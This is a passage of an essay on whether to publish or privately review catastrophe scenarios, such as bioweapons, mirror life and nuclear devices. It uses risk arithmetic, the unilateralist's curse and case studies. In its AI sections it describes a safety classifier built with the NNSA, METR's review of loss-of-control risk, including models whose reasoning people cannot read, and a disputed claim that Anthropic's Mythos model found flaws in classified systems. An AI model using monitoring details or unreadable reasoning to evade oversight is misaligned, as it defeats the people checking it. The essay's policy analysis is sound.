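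They reject the excuse that somebody else will publish the idea anyway, because that may not happen for a long time. Darwin worked out natural selection about 20 years before Wallace did, even though the biologist Thomas Huxley felt stupid for not having thought of it himself when he heard the idea.

For discussions that need a threat, Bakerlee and Alexanian suggest an imaginary respiratory virus that kills 99% of those infected and spreads like measles. They leave its biology undescribed, so people can plan hospitals, masks and vaccines without giving anyone a pathway. But nobody can check a missing pathway for flaws, so the example doesn't help people judge whether such a catastrophe is likely.

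The guidance still allows some discussion of AI. Bakerlee and Alexanian considered the tests of AI models published by March 2024 fairly responsible, because the tests examined known routes to biological harm and could lead companies to improve their safeguards. They think it is generally safe to discuss whether a chatbot can explain a classic weapon, but discussing whether it can invent a new one may be hazardous.

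To the complaint that their rules are awful for people's understanding of the subject, they reply, "Agreed, it's awful." They argue that beginners rarely need details of speculative threats to choose what to work on, since better air, masks and adaptable vaccines help against many such threats. They accept that someone able to develop a countermeasure may need to know more. This is sensible advice for a reading group, but it leaves open who should check the threat models that the experienced people rely on.

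### Two and a half per cent of what?

Bakerlee and Alexanian support their advice with a calculation. They suppose that a new weapon design accounts for 5% of catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years. If nobody mentions it, others will rediscover it and discuss it widely in ten years, leaving 20 years of exposure. Publishing it today would raise the exposure to 30 years, an increase of 50%. If risk grows in proportion to exposure, they conclude, publication could add 2.5 percentage points to the total 30-year risk.

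But the 5% is a share of the existing risk, so half of it is 2.5% of that risk. If the chance of a catastrophe over the 30 years is 10%, publishing raises it by a quarter of a percentage point, to 10.25%. The guidance's figure would be right only if the design had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by itself. With a total risk of 10%, the mistake makes the harm look ten times as large as it is, and more than ten times if the total risk is smaller.

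The corrected figure, a quarter of a percentage point, still supports a good deal of caution. It means one extra catastrophe for every 400 such disclosures, and few blog posts are useful enough to justify that risk.

The example also assumes that the design works, unless the 5% already allows for the chance that it doesn't. If an author assumed success when estimating the 5%, and the design has only a 10% chance of working and can't be repaired, publishing would raise a total risk of 10% to about 10.025%.

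The calculation also assumes that defenders never become able to block the design. If they could instead block it 15 years after hearing about it, and a private warning wouldn't leak, the years of exposure within the 30-year period would be as follows.

| The author's choice | Defence takes 15 years | No defence is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 15 years | 30 years |
| Tell nobody | 15 years, starting in year 10 | 20 years |
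| Warn defenders privately now | 5 years, starting in year 10 | 20 years |

If a defence is possible, publishing brings the dangerous period forward without lengthening it. Delay may still be better, because later technology could make the defence quicker to build. Bakerlee and Alexanian think many biological weaknesses would be very hard to fix, which would put those weaknesses closer to the right-hand column. A private warning does at least as well as silence in both columns, as long as it stays private.

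### Eleven experts

Biosecurity experts disagree on these questions. In *Anonymous answers*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours published responses from 11 experts in government, research and philanthropy. Roughly four wanted more openness, one wanted public disclosure only when absolutely necessary, and most of the others said it depended on the audience and the purpose. 80,000 Hours chose experts it trusted, so these numbers don't show how common each view is.

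The most cautious expert feared that simply acknowledging a possible kind of harm could inspire attackers. The expert pointed out that in the early 1940s even the possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely guarded secret, but this comparison applies only to plans that would work.

Another expert thought exciting stories were the real problem, because anyone who hears that a person in a garage could build a weapon in two months and kill a billion people may want to try. The expert believed the work would actually take years, cost a great deal, meet constant obstacles and probably end in arrest. Zawahiri's message supports this view, since the claim that biological weapons were simple to make was what caught his attention. Correcting such a story by saying that the project would be slow, expensive and likely to fail also gives an attacker very little to work with.

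The same expert described a case in which secrecy weakens a defence. Companies that make DNA to order must judge whether a customer's sequence is dangerous, but the government tells them only some of the sequences it worries about. They may therefore fill an order that an official would have immediately recognised as dangerous.

An expert who wanted much less secrecy suspected that there were "probably severe mistakes in people's threat models", but said nobody could identify them without more information. The expert also said that a few people had gained a lot of influence by controlling sensitive knowledge, and that on subjects where the expert could check their work, they made too many errors to deserve that much trust. This is one person's impression, and errors on other subjects don't prove errors about weapons. But it is a good reason to doubt that the secret plans have been scrutinized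 much better than the public ones.

One supporter of openness argued that capable attackers already read the scientific literature and incapable ones couldn't use a new idea. This leaves out the people in between, who are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". If AI helps these people most, as the evidence about novices and experts suggests it might, the argument is getting weaker.

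The same expert gave a better reason for publicity, from the debate over horsepox, which was that the danger of someone making smallpox wasn't getting enough attention and the solutions needed political action. Officials can't fund a defence against a threat they don't know about. This argument supports publicising the lack of a defence more than publicising how an attacker could exploit it.

### A worked decision

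The forum essayist's test for publication was whether the added protection would outweigh the added danger, but the essay gave no numbers. An author can make the comparison for a plan that may be flawed by estimating the expected number of added deaths:

H × a × (v + (1 − v)r)

H is the number of people a successful attack would kill, a is the added chance that someone attempts it because of the publication, v is the chance that the plan works as written, and r is the chance that an attacker repairs it if it doesn't. Suppose H is 1,000,000, a is 1%, v is 10% and r is 5%. The chance that an attempt succeeds is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, so the expected harm is 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.145 = 1,450 deaths.

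Publishing can also save lives. Suppose the warning would lead defenders to save 5,000 people if the plan works, and a public correction would save 200 if it doesn't, by moving money to better uses. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 5,000 + 0.9 × 200 = 680 lives, less than half the expected harm. All the numbers are invented, but changing them shows what the decision depends on.

| Change to the example | Expected deaths added | Expected lives saved |
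|---|---|---|
| None | 1,450 | 680 |
| The added chance of an attempt is 0.4% | 580 | 680 |
| The warning saves 15,000 people if the plan works | 1,450 | 1,680 |
| Repair is impossible | 1,000 | 680 |
| The plan certainly fails as written | 500 | 200 |
| The plan certainly fails as written, and the chance of repair is 1% | 100 | 200 |

With these numbers, publication is justified only if the plan is very likely to fail as written and an attacker is very unlikely to repair it. If an attacker has a 5% chance of repairing the plan, publishing it does more harm than good even when the author is certain that it would fail as written. If the chance of repair is 1%, the author needs to be about 98% sure that the plan would fail before publishing it does more good than harm.

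The result depends heavily on how much publishing raises the chance that someone attempts the scenario, which nobody has measured. Supporters of openness usually think the increase is tiny, because terrorists prefer guns and bombs. More cautious people think that even a tiny increase matters when the death toll could be enormous. If an author thinks the increase is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%, the average is about 1%. The expected harm is then about the same as if the increase were known to be 1%, even though publishing has a 50% chance of being nearly harmless.

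The benefit of publication should include only what it achieves beyond a private warning, so it is easy to overstate. If a few officials could save 4,500 of the 5,000 people after a private warning, publishing adds only 500 to that part of the estimate, and the total benefit falls from 680 to 230. This is the biosecurity researcher's point about small audiences, and it is probably the best reason to try something else before publishing a pathway.

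An author can also publish less, for example by describing only the missing defence. Suppose this reduces the added chance of an attempt to 0.1% and still saves half as many people if the plan works. Publishing would then be expected to cause 145 deaths and save 250 lives, even without any benefit from correcting a false alarm.

The formula omits deaths from failed attempts and the benefit of attackers wasting their time. It also omits what Crawford and colleagues call idea inoculation, in which people who first meet a bad version of an idea later dismiss a better one. If newspapers publicise a plan for a pandemic and experts then show that it was nonsense, officials may pay less attention to the next warning, which could be sound.

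### Who gains most from the information?

Lewis and colleagues reject a simple choice between openness and secrecy. Their three principles are that scientists should consider the hazard before starting the work, estimate how much the results would help both good and bad actors, and disclose them in the way that puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage. The biosecurity researcher who replied to the forum essay was one of this group, so the similarity between the two arguments isn't independent support for either.

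The second principle helps to settle the dispute over ideas that others could easily rediscover, because the forum essayist and the researcher could each be right about a different kind of attacker. If the likely attackers are a few sophisticated organisations, sharing such an idea adds little risk, because they probably know it already or soon will. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, most of them may not think of even an obvious idea until somebody publishes it.

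Lewis and colleagues also compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. Revealing one piece is less hazardous when many others are still missing, and revealing the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. By the same reasoning, a correction that reveals the hardest piece to find can be more dangerous than the flawed plan it corrects.

Lewis and colleagues treat uncertainty as a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it. That rule is useful for deciding whether to release something, but it is a poor guide to how much to fear it. In the botulinum toxin H case, caution also kept away people who could have reduced the uncertainty. Lewis and colleagues recognise that information which clarifies a hazard is very valuable, and they want more options between full publication and silence, such as checking who has access.

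### Published threat models with parts missing

AI companies face the same choice when they explain which dangers their safeguards address. A company's risk model describes how its AI could lead to serious harm, and publishing it lets outsiders look for mistakes. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. One criterion is whether a company has risk models for all the dangers it has identified and publishes them with potentially dangerous information removed.

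| Score for publishing risk models | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Meta, xAI |
| 25% | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, OpenAI |
| 10% | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver |
| 0% | Microsoft |

Meta earned its score partly by listing threat scenarios for each catastrophe it wants to prevent, and xAI partly by naming critical steps in major scenarios. No company published likelihood and severity scores for the risks it modelled. Readers can therefore learn which scenarios worry a company, but not whether it gives one a 30% or a 0.3% chance of working.

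These grades cover only formal safety policies, so a company that explains its risk models elsewhere gets no credit for it. They are also partly out of date, because in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues had assessed. The grades measure whether a policy describes a practice, not how well the company carries it out, so a company could score well for publishing a pathway with a fatal flaw in it.

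Another criterion, whether independent experts review the risk models, is closer to the problem of hidden flaws. No company scored above 50% on it, and five scored zero. Stelling and colleagues noted that Anthropic, one of the three top scorers, expected outside validation of its threat models for the security of its AI systems but didn't mention such validation for its main areas of risk.

Anthropic does publish a good deal outside its policy. One of its risk reports has a chapter on producing novel chemical and biological weapons, which covers the threat model, the company's AI models' capabilities, its safeguards and its overall risk assessment. In a separate report on its safeguards, Anthropic explained that an unredacted internal version contained information that could help attackers, along with proprietary information and preliminary analyses. These are all understandable reasons to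 remove something, but a reader who finds a gap can't tell whether the missing text described a dangerous step, a trade secret or a calculation that the company wasn't yet sure of.

Anthropic found it striking that every safety framework from the leading AI companies mentioned biological risk. But naming the same risk doesn't mean that each company has found a plan that would work.

Companies also publish accounts of attempts to misuse their products. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some involving biological misuse. The company says it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. According to the American radio station WDBO's coverage of one of its misuse reports, Anthropic said it had a responsibility to disclose such activity and had chosen the most notable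 and novel cases.

That selection makes sense for a warning, but readers can't use it to judge how common such attempts are. A count of all serious attempts, including the hopeless ones, would give them a better idea of how often people try and how often their plans are flawed. The company could publish that count without describing any plan, although the count would leave out anyone who used another company's model or none at all.

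Companies are also becoming less able to judge their own systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier assessments. Its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in its models' capabilities. Publishing every detail of those tests wouldn't remove that uncertainty.

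Anthropic has the opposite problem with governments, because it has limited access to information about actual threats, as it acknowledged when it released Claude Opus 4.6. Intelligence agencies may know which groups are trying to obtain weapons and where they get stuck, while the company knows what its models can explain. If neither can tell the other, the company may spend months guarding against a route that an agency knows won't work, and the agency may dismiss a route even though a new model has just removed its main obstacle.

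## Can a scenario be checked without being published?

An author who shows a scenario to a few trusted experts may get a correction without alarming the public or informing attackers. But each reviewer could leak it, so the author needs enough reviewers to find a flaw but not so many that a leak becomes likely.

### The most optimistic person decides

Suppose 25 people know a scenario that would do more harm than good if published. Each decides alone, wants only what is best for everyone, and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would help. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9^25, or 93%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

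In their model, each person's estimate of the value of publishing equals the true value plus a random error, and a person publishes if the estimate is above zero. If p is the chance that one person wrongly gets a positive estimate, the chance that at least one of N people does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

This can happen even when nobody is selfish or biased. The person with the highest estimate decides for everyone, and as a group grows, that estimate tends to get further above the truth, even though the average estimate tends to get closer to it.

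Someone may publish a possibly flawed plan because they are mistakenly sure it works and think the public needs a warning, or because they are mistakenly sure it is harmless nonsense.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could cause a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and by this account he set off Britain's bomb project. His physics was right, but he later decided that he had overestimated the German threat, and therefore how urgently his colleagues needed to know.

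The curse also works in reverse when a review panel requires unanimity, because the most worried member can block a warning alone. If 25 people must all consent to a useful warning, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 93% chance that at least one of them blocks it.

### Talking, discounting and deferring

The simplest remedy is for everyone to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This can defeat its own purpose when the information is dangerous, because they may disagree about whether to share it at all. People who know the same secret also can't always identify one another, and they may still disagree after a full discussion.

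Each person can instead allow for the curse privately, as a sensible bidder at an auction bids low because the winner has usually overestimated the prize. Someone thinking of publishing would ask what publication is likely to be worth if everybody else who knew the scenario had decided against it. In one worked example, Bostrom and colleagues find that with two people, each should act only if their estimate is more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four people the threshold rises to one standard deviation. Nobody has to meet, but each person needs a rough idea of how many others know the scenario, which the forum commenter with the private scenarios had no way to find out.

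People can also keep their own opinion but let the group decide what to do, for example by majority vote. If 25 people judge independently and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that most of them are wrong is less than one in a million. If any one of them could release the scenario alone, the chance of a wrongful release would be 93%. Even letting one arbitrarily chosen person decide, such as the tallest, would cut that to 10%.

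The vote is only this reliable if the voters form their opinions independently. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, imagined a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from one guru, so the guru's view looks like a consensus and anyone who acts against it looks like a reckless loner. If all 25 voters rely on the same virologist, the majority is as likely to be wrong as the virologist is.

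Deferring to a majority does harm when the majority is wrong. Suppose publication would do good, but each of the 25 has a 60% chance of thinking otherwise, perhaps because they work in a cautious field. A majority vote would then suppress the warning 85% of the time, but somebody would almost certainly publish it if everyone acted alone. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They concede that historical examples may not support their principle, though they suspect that people remember the successful rebels better than the harmful ones.

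The LessWrong essay takes this concession as evidence that people should usually act on their own judgement. It says that weapons technology needs more caution, but claims that well-meaning individuals play at most a minor part there. One of Bostrom and colleagues' cases counts against that claim. In the late 1970s, staff at the *Progressive* magazine worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

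In many fields, institutions already limit the damage from one person's mistake. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a chemist who is too hopeful about a new malaria drug. The mistake does little harm because later stages of testing are meant to find side effects. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, which lack such stages. AI-enabled catastrophe scenarios can fall into all three groups.

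### Mirror life: objections inside, then everything in public

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life almost always uses the same one. A mirror bacterium would be made from the opposite forms. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* against creating one. The risks they described include untreatable infections and irreversible disruption of ecosystems (Stanford University, 2024).

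According to JCVI, an American genomics institute, the article had 38 authors in nine countries, including experts in immunology, plant pathology, ecology and planetary science. An immunologist in the group could object to a claim about infection, or an ecologist to a claim about spread, before publication. The three analysts never met with such a group. But an author list includes only people who agreed to sign, so we can't tell from it how many experts had doubts and stayed off it.

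The authors released a 300-page technical report with their article on mirrored life, so critics could read the detailed argument as soon as the public heard the conclusion. Readers of Wein's newspaper article about poisoned milk had to wait weeks for the paper behind it. McCarty and Moorhouse published an essay about the report, *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, on the same day it came out. They called the risks uncertain, but thought it best not to find out. Some of the report's authors also helped plan meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore for 2025, where other people could scrutinise the findings.

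A critic can therefore answer the mirror-life warning fully and publicly, though the reply may not reach everyone who saw only a headline. The objection that mirror bacteria would be less dangerous than described is the hardest to settle, because the decisive test would require making them.

Publication was also safer here than it would be for most catastrophe scenarios. JCVI estimated that nobody would be able to make mirror bacteria for at least a decade, so critics had years to find mistakes before an attacker could use the idea. Scientists had already begun early work towards making them for harmless purposes. The unilateralist's curse applied to these scientists too, since the laboratory most hopeful about the benefits would be the most likely to go ahead. A private warning would not have reached any laboratory that the authors didn't know about. Neither of these reasons to publish applies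 to a scenario that a determined person could carry out with only a chatbot.

### Access by application

In 2025 a team led by Microsoft published a study of the software that companies use to screen DNA orders. *Science* had rejected the first version because its description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team was trying to stop attackers from reproducing the work, so the rejection didn't surprise Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, but honest critics needed the same details that attackers did.

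The team and the journal decided to publish the paper but restrict access to the data and software. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), decides who has a legitimate reason to see them. According to The Tech, there are different levels of access, each person's request is decided individually, and *Science* had never used such a system before.

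This resembles the neutral third party that Paul Keim suggested after the dispute over botulinum toxin H, when other scientists could only ask the discoverer for the sequence.

However, IBBIS has some ties to the study. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists Tessa Alexanian, a member of IBBIS's staff, among the contributors, and The Tech reports that Horvitz endowed the non-profit that manages access. Someone who worked on a study understands its dangers well but may be slower to see why a hostile critic needs the data. These ties don't mean that IBBIS has treated any applicant unfairly, but they are a good reason to let applicants appeal to someone else.

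The contributors also included people from Integrated DNA Technologies and Twist Bioscience, two companies that make DNA to order, so people who knew how screening works in practice were involved before publication.

An approved reader who finds a mistake can say publicly that the study is wrong, but may have to leave out the restricted evidence. Most people would then see a detailed claim in a famous journal and a critic's denial without the evidence behind it. Other approved readers could at least check the denial.

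The arrangement would work less well for a catastrophe scenario than for a data set. A journal can publish a study's conclusion and restrict access to the data, but with some plans the general idea is most of the danger. If the journal keeps the idea secret as well, the person who knows why the plan would fail won't know to apply for access. Even if a shipping expert hears about the plan and applies, a biosecurity organisation may not see why someone in shipping should read a plan about a virus.

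### Using nuclear secrets without publishing them

People who know exactly why an amateur's nuclear weapon would fail often can't legally explain it. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, found a way to use some of this knowledge without publishing it.

NNSA staff spent a year testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave the company a list of signs that a conversation might be about making a weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning ones.

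The agency couldn't reveal its secrets, and Anthropic didn't want to reveal its users' conversations, so Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. The agency told Anthropic whether the classifier had judged them correctly, and Anthropic used the answers to refine it.

In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and was right 96.2% of the time overall. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were concerning, so if there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. Finding no false alarms among 80 prompts isn't enough to confidently rule out a false-alarm rate of almost 4%. Even at a 1% rate, if one nuclear conversation in 10,000 were dangerous, the classifier would raise about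 100 false alarms for each real case it caught.

In use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. A second tool, which analyses several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

This is a promising way to build a safeguard, but the public learns little from it about how large the danger is. The classifier sorts conversations by topic, and a bomb plan that would fail can cover the same topics as one that would work. Officials could have built the same classifier whether they had privately concluded that Claude's help would be worthless to a bomb-maker or very valuable.

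Digi24's *Guvernul SUA se teme că AI-ul ar putea crea o armă nucleară*, a Romanian account of a WIRED article, says the agency and the company were both rather vague about the risks. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists supported the cooperation and thought some caution was worthwhile, but warned that it puts a lot of trust in whoever decides what belongs in the classifier. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute questioned whether largely unregulated companies should have access to such sensitive information.

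Other companies may learn more than the public does. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint body. According to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the forum releases material on this subject only after expert review, because publication could create information and attention hazards. That rule is sensible for descriptions of how a catastrophe could happen, but it could also hold back a reassuring conclusion whose reasons are secret.

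The arrangement also depends on the government and the company continuing to work together, and in 2026 a political dispute unrelated to the classifier put that in doubt. PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety* (2026) reports that on 27 February the administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after a dispute over AI safeguards. A week later, Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026) reported that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of its technology.

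### Questions that reviewers couldn't ask

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, faced similar restrictions while assessing the risk of companies losing control of their AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part in its Frontier Risk Report. The person who ran the process described it in a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI.

METR had to explain in advance how each piece of information it wanted to publish was closely connected to the risk. It could ask about specific worries, such as whether a company's models reasoned in a form that people can't read. It couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, though the answer might have revealed a problem nobody had thought of. A friend of the author compared this to inspecting a building's security by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

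Lawyers and communications staff looked at the answers before METR received them, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months, only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. In one exercise, an employee worked alone for three weeks and had to avoid revealing anything in meetings with their manager. When METR could finally talk to a wider range of people, those people raised many new considerations.

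This is good evidence that a small, secretive review can miss things, because adding people to a discussion that had already lasted months brought up new considerations. But it is one participant's account, and the author doesn't say whether any of the new points changed METR's conclusions. The author also wants evaluators to have much more access, which would benefit METR.

The post recommends "total research transparency", under which almost everyone could see what AI researchers see, except protected material such as customer data and the models themselves. Its author admits that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and that METR will probably have to settle for something more limited. This much openness would be unsuitable for plans that human attackers could use. But a scenario's author can still adopt a less radical part of the proposal and let reviewers ask open-ended questions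 and talk to one another.

### Who gets into the room

Every additional reviewer makes a leak more likely. If each has a 20% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, as in the earlier model, going from 10 to 25 reviewers raises the group's chance of finding it from 89% to over 99%. If each also has a 1% chance of leaking the plan, the chance of a leak rises from about 10% to 22%. The extra reviewers are probably worth it for a plan that could do limited harm, but they are much harder to justify for one that could kill millions.

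An author can reduce the damage from a leak by showing each expert only the steps in their own field. But then none of them could spot a flaw that depends on how steps from different fields interact. A coordinator who sees the whole scenario could look for such flaws, though the review would then depend heavily on one person's knowledge.

Choosing better reviewers can be safer than adding more of them. Armstrong complains that scientists who had altered flu viruses relied partly on reviewers with closely aligned priorities when critics challenged them. Those reviewers could judge an ordinary experiment well enough but had little experience of extremely rare disasters. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues propose that AI companies set up Catastrophic Risk Review Boards with members from their safety and security teams. Such a board would be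 quick to assemble and less likely to leak than an outside panel, but its members would share an employer and probably many assumptions. A scenario that combines biology and shipping would still need a reviewer who knows about ships.

### Believing a verdict without the reasons

After a private review, the public may hear only the verdict. How much it should reassure people depends on whether they think the reviewers would have admitted that the plan works. For example, suppose a plan has a 30% chance of working, and the panel rejects 95% of flawed plans but also 10% of working ones. If the panel says the plan would fail, the chance that it works drops to about 4%. But if there was a 20% chance that the panel would have said so whatever it found, to avoid a panic, the chance that the plan works drops only to about 11%.

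A public dispute about Anthropic's Mythos model shows how little outsiders can do to judge competing claims about secret systems. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that the model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours, and he attributed the claim to the head of the National Security Agency. NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems* carried a more modest account from an unnamed official, who said that the model had found certain weaknesses within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The agency and Anthropic declined to comment.

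The official's version sounds more plausible, since finding a weakness is easier than using it. But the correction couldn't settle the matter even after the press reported it, because neither side published the test results. People who heard the senator had to weigh a named politician, citing a general, against an unnamed official.

Reviewers can make their verdicts easier to trust by recording them for later checking. Wasil and colleagues suggest that AI companies store sensitive findings in private, timestamped repositories. A panel could store its verdicts and reasons in the same way, and another panel could check them once new defences had made the plans less dangerous. If the first panel had been right in 95 of 100 such cases, the public would have reason to believe its next verdict without being told why the plan would fail.
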